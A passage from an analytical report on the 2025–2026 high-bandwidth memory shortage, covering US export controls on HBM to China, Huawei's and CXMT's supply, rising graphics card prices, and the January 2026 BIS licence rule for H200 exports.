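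This category no longer covers HBM once it is inside a package whose main function is processing. BIS then classifies the whole package by TPP and performance density, neither of which measures memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that some HBM attached to simple processors reached China after the deadline, but that this trade had apparently stopped by September 2025.

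The other half of the rule concerns the machines China would need to make its own HBM. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 24 types of equipment and three types of software. They include machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias, if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and the machine etches quickly and uniformly enough for mass production. BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made equipment if it contains a chip made with American tools, as nearly all of it does. However, it exempted exporters in listed allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that have their own controls.

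BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which it uses to decide which factories can't buy American equipment. The old definition covered DRAM with a feature size of 18 nanometres or less. A manufacturer could stay above that limit and still fit much more memory into the same space by stacking dies. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre or has very small memory cells. A 24 GB HBM3E stack holds about 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, so a factory that makes HBM now counts as advanced even if its individual dies use fairly old technology.

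### The stockpile

Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the HBM limits, and the US government had been signalling them for about nine months. Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win a place in the main Western accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks in all. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The rest came from other suppliers or by other routes. (Later accounts often attribute all 13 million to Samsung.)

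The figure of seven million stacks in a month is an analyst's estimate. Epoch AI values them at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. That is a little over half of the $2.65 billion that buyers outside the four big American designers spent on HBM in the whole quarter, a high but possible share.

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, carries eight stacks. The number of working accelerators that a supply of memory allows is therefore

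accelerators = stacks ÷ 8 × share of packages that work

Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is right only if every package works. Grunewald and Akula repeat the 1.6 million in their AI Frontiers commentary of February 2026. A few paragraphs earlier, however, they assume that only 70% of packages work when they estimate what China could build with its own memory in 2026. The same assumption should apply to the stockpile:

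| Supply of HBM | Stacks | Accelerators if all packages work | Accelerators at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 13 million | 1,625,000 | 1,138,000 |
| Chinese output in 2026, Grunewald and Akula | 7 million | 875,000 | 613,000 |
| Chinese output in 2026, Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 |

(Grunewald and Akula write that China could make 7 million "dies". They must mean stacks. Seven million dies would make 875,000 8-high stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working accelerators, whereas their own total is 600,000.)

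Estimates of Huawei's later production fit the lower stockpile figure better. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025. In a 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the leftover stockpile, together with HBM smuggled in 2025, could support another 430,000 in 2026, for a total of about 1.08 million. This only roughly supports the 70% yield, because some of the stacks went into an older model, the 910B, and would be missing from the total at any yield.

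Huawei had also stockpiled logic dies. It obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in breach of export controls, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, which need two each. Its HBM stockpile was enough for a similar number. SMIC could replace the logic dies when they ran out, but nobody in China could replace the HBM.

### What China has made since

The two forecasts for Chinese HBM production in 2026, made only five months apart, differ by a factor of 3.5. Both depend mostly on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. CXMT could make well over 250,000 wafers a month in late 2025, and Patel and colleagues thought that less than half of this capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But it lacked stacking experience and the equipment to convert DRAM lines into HBM lines.

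By late 2026 CXMT was still at an early stage of producing HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making it in small quantities. This was "risk production", an early run before the manufacturer has fully qualified the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* names Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the accelerator designer Cambricon as the companies testing the memory. At the end of October, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* carried a Reuters report that limited production would start within two months. Only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like HBM3. At those yields CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

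Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (25 November 2026) concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, with no confirmed output. CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), due at the end of the year. The plant's reported capacity is 30,000 "units" a month, which presumably means wafers, because 30,000 stacks would supply fewer than 4,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

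Huawei has nevertheless increased its output. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and it breaks the total down by the source of the memory:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Leftover foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
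| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of these depend on Chinese HBM. They are a 96 GB version, so together they carry as much memory as 180,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. That is close to the 175,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues' 2 million stacks would allow at a 70% yield, and less than a third of Grunewald and Akula's 600,000. Even 240,000 may be too high, because the 950DT was due only in the last quarter of 2026 and the reports from October and November describe samples and small runs. Grunewald and Akula called their estimate highly uncertain, and it now looks several times too large.

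Half of Huawei's output avoids the HBM shortage by using other memory. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 TB/s, half the speed of the 910C. For the 70 GB model, that limits a single user to about 23 tokens a second, versus 46 on a 910C. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, where arithmetic usually matters more, and reserves HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers. But Huawei calls the memory in both chips proprietary HBM and doesn't disclose who makes it. Based on the 950PR's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM, Epoch AI infers that the chip uses another type of memory.

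Prices also suggest a severe shortage. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, another Reuters report, carried by The Standard, says that in September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon and two smaller rivals had raised prices by similar amounts. Their grey-market suppliers charge several times what buyers outside China pay for HBM. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it offers a little over half as much.

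Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the total computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These comparisons use total processing performance (TPP), which doesn't account for memory or software.

### How much the limits have changed

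Patel and colleagues credit the controls with a much larger effect. They calculate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The calculation is based on how many logic dies SMIC could have supplied, but 5 million 910Cs would also need 40 million stacks of HBM. At Samsung's 2024 price, those would cost $8 billion, almost a quarter of global spending on HBM in 2025. With all three manufacturers sold out, Chinese buyers would have had to outbid Nvidia and Google for most of the stacks. Given what they now pay on the grey market, they would surely have got some, but probably far fewer than 40 million.

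During a shortage, banning HBM sales to one country mostly changes who receives the memory. The stacks that Samsung can't sell to China go to American designers instead. The limits have therefore hurt Chinese designers, and they may have made American accelerators slightly cheaper or more plentiful than they would otherwise have been.

According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked the United States in the 2025 trade talks to relax the limits on HBM, and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is also some evidence that China cannot easily replace the restricted HBM, because governments seldom use their bargaining power to get things they can easily find elsewhere.

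### Whether to tighten them

Grunewald and Akula argue that the limits work, though some restricted goods still reach China, and that the United States should base them on what China can make in quantity rather than on how far ahead American products are. They want the United States to bring new rules into force with almost no notice, add CXMT to the Entity List (the register of foreign companies that American firms can't supply without a special licence) and extend the equipment limits to hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes stacks thinner and that future generations of HBM will probably need. They also want more enforcement staff and rewards for whistleblowers.

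The omission of CXMT is the hardest gap to defend. BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List in December 2024 but left out CXMT, the company most likely to make Chinese HBM. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT can still buy leading machines for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers, and that Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or never. In the meantime, American equipment makers lose sales while China still gets the machines.

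New limits on equipment would also take time to have an effect. According to one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT had probably stockpiled enough machinery for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. The limits would have a larger effect on plants that CXMT is still equipping. It planned to start installing machines in its new Shanghai factory in the second half of 2026, and that factory should have two to three times the capacity of its Hefei base. The longer a new rule is delayed, the less of this equipment it would block.

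The main diplomatic objection concerns South Korea. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a paper by Li, Anderson and colleagues for a policy-scholars programme, argues that Seoul depends on the United States for security and on China for trade, and tries to avoid choosing between them. Samsung and SK Hynix make nearly 80% of the world's HBM, so the American limits depend on their cooperation. Li and colleagues warn that if the two companies bear too much of the cost, compliance will gradually weaken. They recommend predictable rules and shared investment, such as the American grant of up to $458 million for SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana.

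The limits on HBM sales cost the Korean companies little at the moment, because they can sell every stack they make elsewhere, but the cost could become substantial in a glut. The limits on equipment for their factories in China are a heavier burden. In August 2025 the United States revoked the standing permissions that let those factories receive American equipment, and the Commerce Department said it did not intend to license expansions or upgrades there. If that policy holds, it also restricts projects that would increase the world's memory supply during a shortage, such as Samsung's conversion of its Xi'an plant.

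The two sides take opposite positions on giving companies advance notice of new limits. Li and colleagues treat Samsung's rush of sales in December 2024 as a sign of how quickly companies must adapt to unstable rules, but Samsung was responding to a clear deadline. Grunewald and Akula would remove the deadline, which would have kept at most 7 million HBM stacks out of China, enough for about 610,000 working 910Cs. The other 6 million arrived by other routes or before the announcement, when buyers could already see the limits coming. Consulting allies takes months and makes that kind of stockpiling likely, so the United States can't consult fully and still surprise buyers. Grunewald and Akula openly choose speed. Their case is stronger for HBM, which a buyer can ship and store by the million, than for equipment, where the United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to pass matching rules.

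A different objection is that pressure encourages China to become self-sufficient. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that each restriction added to sales of finished H200s, which the United States began to license in January 2026, may shorten the period in which China still depends on American technology and the controls still give leverage. The argument applies at least as well to memory. A Chinese accelerator designer that could buy freely from SK Hynix would have little reason to buy CXMT's expensive HBM3E, which performs like HBM3. Because of the limits, CXMT has customers for it, and their orders pay for the practice the company needs.

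But Tang and Tran's own findings weaken the objection. They see no sign that the offer of H200s has changed Beijing's drive to replace American technology, so a softer policy on memory might not change it either. CXMT had already begun work on HBM3E in 2024, and a state investment fund launched that May put $2 billion into the company. The limits probably sped up a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It calculates that by then Huawei's weak processors will have started to constrain it more than its memory supply, and that even smuggling ten times the domestic supply of HBM would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

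The memory shortage is now bringing CXMT more money than any of these policies. CXMT made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Its July share listing raised another 57.9 billion yuan, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. Nearly all the profit must come from ordinary DRAM, which for now gives CXMT a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. It earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of the year, and its prospectus lists no HBM project. But the same profits can pay for factories that would take it from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000. If ordinary DRAM becomes cheap again, CXMT will have the wafers and a reason to turn them into HBM, and its main constraint will be the stacking equipment it can buy.

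## How the shortage reached graphics cards, late 2025 to December 2026

High DRAM prices have enriched CXMT, but they have also made graphics cards scarce. Most buyers want the cards for games, but they are also among the cheapest hardware that students, small firms and home users can use to run AI models at a useful speed. Card prices rose 44% on average between July and November 2026, according to a survey by the reviewing channel Hardware Unboxed, reported in 24.kg's *Видеокарты по всему миру подорожали на 44 процента*.

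### From server orders to the price of a card

The GDDR on graphics cards competes for wafers with both HBM and ordinary server memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that HBM makes up about 20% of DRAM production in 2026 and that about 70% of all DRAM goes to AI data centres. If both figures use the same measure, those data centres take much more ordinary server memory than HBM.

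These orders have pushed up the price of DDR5. According to TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026), the contract price of a 2 GB chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4 to $24 per gigabyte. GDDR prices are less public, but a manufacturer that can get $24 a gigabyte for DDR5 has little reason to sell GDDR7 for much less.

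Nvidia passes the cost on through the kits of parts it sells to board makers such as Asus, Gigabyte and Zotac. It raised the price of these kits in July 2026, and later reports put the increase as high as 30%, according to Windows Central's *I discovered it's cheaper to buy an entire pre-built RTX 5090* (2026). Board makers also can't ship a card if they are missing a single part, such as one of the four 2 GB memory chips usually used in an 8 GB card.

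Big PC makers were affected by the price increase later because they buy parts in bulk and in advance. Windows Central found that, for a while, HP was selling a complete desktop with an RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, for $4,390. The cheapest RTX 5090 alone cost $4,800 at the online retailer Newegg.

### Why cheap cards and 16 GB cards are both under pressure

If only the price of memory changes, then

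rise in a card's cost = memory's share of the cost × rise in the price of memory

In this example, the price of GDDR doubles from $10 to $20 per gigabyte, while the other parts still cost $120 for a cheap card and $500 for an expensive one. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Card | Memory cost before | Total cost before | Total cost after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, 8 GB | $80 | $200 | $280 | 40% |
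| Cheap, 16 GB | $160 | $280 | $440 | 57% |
| Expensive, 16 GB | $160 | $660 | $820 | 24% |

If the board maker and the shop together add a quarter to the cost, the price of the cheap 8 GB card rises from $250 to $350. Many of its buyers chose it because they couldn't afford more, so the companies may have to accept a lower margin or stop making it. In November 2025 a Korean newspaper reported that Nvidia and AMD were considering dropping some cheap models for this reason (Thubron, 2025, *Nvidia and AMD could kill some low- to mid-range graphics cards*).

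The cheap card with 16 GB does worst because it combines an inexpensive processor with a lot of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti, for example, comes with 8 GB or 16 GB and the same processor. At launch in 2025 the two versions cost $379 and $429, so the second 8 GB brought in only $50. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) says Nvidia was reportedly dividing up its memory according to how much money each gigabyte could earn. By that rule the 16 GB version is an obvious candidate for cuts, since it earned $27 per gigabyte at launch prices and the 8 GB version earned $47. But the rule can't fully explain Nvidia's choices, because the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 earned the most per gigabyte, about $62, and they have been scarce too.

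By December 2026 the 8 GB version cost $470 in the United States and the 16 GB version more than $750, according to UNIAN's *Техноблогер назвав найвигідніші та найбільш переоцінені відеокарти 2026 року* (2026), which relays figures from the YouTube channel Tech YES City. The price gap had grown from $50 to at least $280, or by a factor of at least 5.6. The DDR5 contract price rose by a factor of 5.5 between October 2025 and September 2026. Because the two versions are otherwise nearly identical, the gap is probably the best public evidence of how memory alone has affected card prices, though its close match with the DDR5 increase is partly luck.

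The gap grew by about $230 for 8 GB, or $29 per gigabyte. The last column below applies that rate to each card's memory to give a rough estimate. The current prices come from UNIAN, except for the RTX 5070's, which is the $900 in TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026).

| Card | Memory | Launch price | Price, late 2026 | Increase | Increase that memory would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
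| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $449 | $200 | $230 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $460 | $161 | $230 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $470 | $91 | $230 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $750 | $321 | $460 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $900 | $351 | $350 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,469 | $720 | $460 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $2,118 | $1,119 | $460 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $6,899 | $4,900 | $920 |

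Companies thought of dropping the cheaper cards first, but the prices of these cards were among the last to rise, and they have gone up by less than the price of their memory seems to have. Nvidia and the board makers may still be using memory they bought earlier, or earning less on each card. Neither can last, and there are signs that this is ending. Earlier in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* found that the RTX 5050 was the least affected card, at only 20% above its launch price. Its lowest US price then rose from $310 to $420 in one month, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), although it rose only a little in most other countries.

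Memory explains only about a fifth of the RTX 5090's price increase, and less if AI users have also pushed up the price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. Most of the rest must come from buyers competing for a small number of cards. GSMinfo's *Найкращі відеокарти листопада 2026 року* (2026) reports Hardware Unboxed's view that Nvidia now puts most of the RTX 5090's processors into the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that sells for about $16,000, and into other AI products. A Pro 6000 uses 96 GB of memory, three times as much as an RTX 5090, but earns Nvidia much more per processor. This suggests that Nvidia is short of processors as well as memory.

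### From delayed models to falling shipments

The first graphics cards to disappear had not yet been released. By November 2025, Thubron reports, Nvidia seemed to have delayed or cancelled its RTX 50 Super cards, which were rumoured to have more memory than the existing models. GDDR7 had become so expensive that Nvidia would have had to charge far more for the Super cards. Well into 2026, Kampman (2026), in *Get this spiffy, stealthy MSI RTX 5090 for just $4,299*, still saw no new GeForce cards on the way.

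At the start of 2026, a post on Board Channels, a Chinese trade forum, claimed to give Nvidia's supply plan for the first quarter. The 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti, the 8 GB RTX 5060 and the 12 GB RTX 5070 would together make up about 75% of supply. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* (2026) took the figure from another website's account of the post, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Later events fit the report fairly well. The 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti had the smallest percentage increase of any card in December, and by then the RTX 5070 had become the most common card among users of Steam, the largest PC games shop.

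Asus had meanwhile said that the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti had effectively reached end of life. It then retracted this and said it would keep selling both that card and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. It blamed their uneven availability mainly on "memory supply constraints". This is better evidence than the forum post because it comes directly from a large board maker.

Zotac's South Korean division went further in a notice to customers in late January. According to a translation quoted in *Zotac warns memory crisis poses an existential threat to graphics card makers* (Sims, 2026), the division called memory prices unreasonable and worried about the survival of companies that make and distribute graphics cards. The notice was mainly about a change to a reward-points scheme, so Zotac had a reason to make the situation sound as bad as possible.

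Nvidia was calmer but also expected shortages. In February its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that supply constraints would hold back the gaming business in the next quarter "and beyond", PC Gamer's *'We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming'* reports. The company did not say whether it was short of GDDR7 or of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns of constrained supply of gaming GPUs* (2026).

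Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) reports that companies shipped 24.3 million desktop cards in the first half of 2026, up from 20.8 million a year earlier, and that the second quarter's 12.5 million was the most since early 2022. Shipments rose even though the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research expected the market for PCs and graphics cards to shrink by almost 10% in 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026). The firm suggested that people were buying early because they expected prices to rise further.

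PC Partner, the company that owns Zotac, did not share in this growth. It said in August that shortages had reduced its card sales in the first half, and that shortages of entry-level cards would become even more severe in the second. Its average price was up 10.7% on the year and its revenue up 1.5%, so if cards brought in all its revenue, it sold about 8% fewer. Yet its net profit rose from $31.9 million to $69.5 million, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026). Zotac's fears for the survival of card makers look exaggerated, at least for its own parent company and so far. (A small distributor with no stock to sell at the higher prices may well be in real trouble.)

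Graphics card shipments finally fell in the third quarter, to 11.22 million, 9.9% fewer than in the second, according to *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026). Over the past ten years, third-quarter shipments have grown by an average of 13.6% from the previous quarter, as PC makers and shops stock up for the holidays. Peddie attributes the fall to higher prices and to people having bought early.

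Shrinking supply was probably the larger cause of the fall, because cards became much more expensive as sales fell. If gamers had simply lost interest, cards should have become cheaper. Shipments of desktop processors rose 24% in the same quarter, according to eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* (2026), so weak PC sales don't explain the fall. ITHome's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026) adds that shipments of GPU boards for data centres rose 29%. In the first half, when prices and sales rose together, demand was the stronger force.

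The forecast of a 10% fall in 2026 will almost certainly prove wrong for desktop cards. About 35.5 million shipped in the first nine months, against 44.8 million in the whole of 2025, so a 10% fall would require fewer than 5 million to ship in the last quarter. The firm now expects the decline to come later, with 33.6 million cards in 2028.

Nvidia's graphics revenue has grown throughout this period. Its graphics segment, which also includes products other than desktop gaming cards, had revenue of $9.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 62% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was only about 8% of the company's revenue, so Nvidia has little reason to favor cards when it has to choose between making more of them and making more accelerators.

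AMD has gained a little from this. eTeknix's *AMD Radeon Takes the Lead Over Nvidia in US GPU Sales* reports that Radeon cards outsold Nvidia's on Amazon's US site in late November, partly because the 16 GB RX 9070 XT cost $920 while most versions of the competing RTX 5070 Ti cost more than $1,700. The advantage may not last, since shops could run out of cards they bought at older prices. Hardware Unboxed found that the price of the RX 9070 XT rose 10% in November.

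### What an RTX 5090 costs

The press has reported RTX 5090 prices from $4,300 to more than $10,000, partly because the price changed so quickly. The median US price was $4,299 in June. The lowest online price was $5,199 at the start of September, and less than two weeks later the big online shops had sold out of their own stock. Independent sellers were asking $6,500 to $9,500, while Micro Center still had some cards in its physical stores for $4,299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Rumours then spread that Nvidia would withdraw the card from shops, and prices above $10,000 appeared. By mid-November Newegg had 21 models in stock, starting at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (2026).

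Engadget writes that the card sells for $4,920 "above" its suggested price of $1,999, which makes the full price about $6,900. Other sources support reading $4,920 as the markup rather than the full price. TechRadar listed one at $6,499.99 on Black Friday, GSMinfo gives about $6,500 and UNIAN gives $6,899.

The German price tracker Geizhals is a useful check because it compares many shops. Its cheapest RTX 5090 cost €7,176 including tax on 30 November, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026). Without Germany's 19% sales tax, that is about €6,030, or roughly $7,000 at $1.16 to the euro. So at the beginning of December 2026, an RTX 5090 cost around $6,500 to $7,000 before tax, between 3.3 and 3.5 times its launch price.

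The price was also falling, as the same Asus model had cost €8,899 at some point in the previous two weeks. In *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, Leong (2026) relayed a report from Chinese suppliers that versions of the card would go up by as much as $500 in November. Hardware Unboxed's survey instead found the card 4% cheaper that month, while graphics card prices in general rose 6%. Hardwareluxx asks whether sellers have run out of people willing to pay €8,000.

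### Running AI models on graphics cards

There seem to be no good figures on who uses graphics cards for AI. Typical users include students and academics who study or adapt small open models, firms that don't want to send confidential documents to a cloud company, and people who generate text or images at home. Kampman names this kind of use as one reason for the RTX 5090's price. The pattern of prices also suggests this, because the RTX 5090 has risen far more than the rest of the range and is the only card in it with 32 GB of memory, which few games need.

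A graphics card's memory limits which models it can run. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, which fits easily on an RTX 5090 but leaves no room for the key-value cache on a 16 GB card. Users often store each weight in four bits instead, which shrinks the model to 4 GB with some loss of accuracy, so that even an 8 GB card can hold it. A model with 30 billion weights takes 15 GB in the same format, so the owner of an 8 GB card has to keep part of it in the computer's much slower main memory.

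For one user running a small model, a good graphics card is fairly close to an accelerator in speed. Nvidia lists the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as 1,792 gigabytes per second, so the card could produce at most 112 tokens a second with the 16 GB model, compared with at most 209 on an H100. The actual difference is probably smaller, because the H100 fell far short of its theoretical speed in Chen's tests of models about this size.

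Bigger models need several cards. For the 70 GB model, suppose that each card holds some of the layers and the cards work one after another. One pass through the weights then takes as long as reading 70 GB at the speed of a single card:

| Hardware | Total memory | Cost, late 2026 | Cost per GB | Most tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 16 GB RTX 5060 Tis | 80 GB | $3,750 | $47 | 6 |
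| Three RTX 5090s | 96 GB | $19,500 | $203 | 26 |
| One RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | $16,000 | $167 | 26 |

An H100 could reach 48. The costs exclude the rest of the computer, and an ordinary desktop has no space for five cards. Still, the table shows another reason 16 GB cards are under pressure. They are a cheap way to get a lot of memory if the user can accept a slow model.

The RTX 5090 is much less of a bargain than it was. In September Tom's Hardware judged it attractive for an AI server even at $5,000, because the 48 GB workstation card it was compared with cost $7,000 to $9,000 and had a slower version of the same processor. At $6,500 the RTX 5090 costs more per gigabyte than the Pro 6000, though it is still cheaper for someone whose model fits in 32 GB. A small lab that wants to run the 70 GB model on three RTX 5090s would have paid about $6,000 for them at launch prices and now needs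 more than three times as much. The main alternative is to rent accelerators from a cloud company.

Graphics cards are a poor substitute for accelerators in large-scale training because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. H100s in the same server do this over dedicated links at up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, while RTX 5090s have to use the computer's expansion slots, at no more than 64. Adding cards therefore helps less and less as the model grows. The slower connection also limits how well a group of cards can serve a large model to many people at once. An AI company that can't get accelerators may well still buy some graphics cards for smaller jobs.

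The amount of memory on the next graphics cards will strongly affect what individuals and small labs can do with their own hardware. Card memory has grown with each generation, but Peddie warns that manufacturers may hold it steady for longer or raise prices instead. Open models that need more than 16 GB would then stay out of reach for most graphics card owners, even if the cards' processors keep getting faster.

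## Export licences that depend on US supply, January 2026

In January 2026 the United States made some of its export licences for accelerators depend on whether American customers could get enough of them. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had normally refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200 in China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of these applications and required exporters to certify that the sale would not make American buyers wait.

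All three memory makers were already warning of shortages, so whether an H200 for China delayed an American order would depend largely on HBM supply. The rule's supply conditions don't mention memory.

### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure covers all the memory the chip reads directly, whether HBM in the package or GDDR on the board. This limit partly fills a gap in BIS's older thresholds for finished accelerators, which ignore memory. A chip just under the bandwidth limit could generate at most about 93 tokens a second for one user of the 70 GB model.

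The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B300's bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second alone excludes it. Exporters must also report how much memory is in the package, but BIS set no limit on it. The policy covers only models that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new chip that Nvidia designed for China to fall just below the limits wouldn't qualify.

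The chips must also ship from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each shipment to America first, where an independent laboratory checks a sample against the specifications in the application. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the White House announced a 25% tariff on imports of chips in this performance range at the same time, with an exemption for chips that stay in American data centres. The government collects its share of the Chinese sales through this tariff.

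### What the exporter certifies about supply

The application requires nine certifications. Most concern the buyer, who must not be a military user, must screen its own customers and must keep the chips secure. The certifications about supply contain three separate promises.

Nvidia must not fill a Chinese order if doing so would cause "any delay" to a new or existing American order for any of its advanced chips, including Blackwell and Rubin accelerators as well as H200s. Read literally, this condition still applies after BIS grants the licence, so Nvidia would have to hold back an approved shipment if sending it would delay an American order.

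However, BIS allows for "normal lead times" without defining "normal". If memory is so scarce that American customers usually wait nine months for a B300, Nvidia could argue that nine months is the normal lead time and that its Chinese sales delay nobody. The same sales might fail the test if BIS compared against lead times from before the shortage.

Nvidia must also certify that making the chips won't divert "global foundry capacity" from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

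Finally, there is a cap on volume. The introduction to the rule expresses it in units, and the regulation itself in total computing power:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

For a single model the two versions are the same, because every H200 has the same TPP. At the limit, China would have a third of the H200s in the two markets combined. To send 2 million to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped 4 million to American customers.

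The cap does little to protect current supply, because it counts all shipments to American customers since the model went on sale. Suppose Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers by the end of 2025 and then moved all those customers to Blackwell. In 2026 it could still make 600,000 H200s with newly made memory and send them all to China without exceeding the cap.

### How many B300s the memory would make

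The day after BIS announced the rule, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the supply of memory. He praised the certification but doubted that Nvidia could meet it (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The H200 uses HBM3E, and so does the GB300, the system built around the B300. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the rest with memory that American customers could otherwise use. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 25 January on how the supply of HBM3E would affect licences.

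Nvidia replied that it "can serve all approved H200 orders without impacting other products or customers", according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*. Earlier that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said the memory shortage would not hurt Nvidia much because the company was the only buyer of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

The memory in two H200s is almost enough for one B300, and the other main components match closely too:

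| | Two H200s | One B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 282 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM3E stacks | 12, each 8-high | 8, each 12-high |
| DRAM dies | 96 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth | 9.6 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Logic dies | 2 | 2 |

(Each H200 physically contains 144 GB, of which Nvidia makes 141 GB available.)

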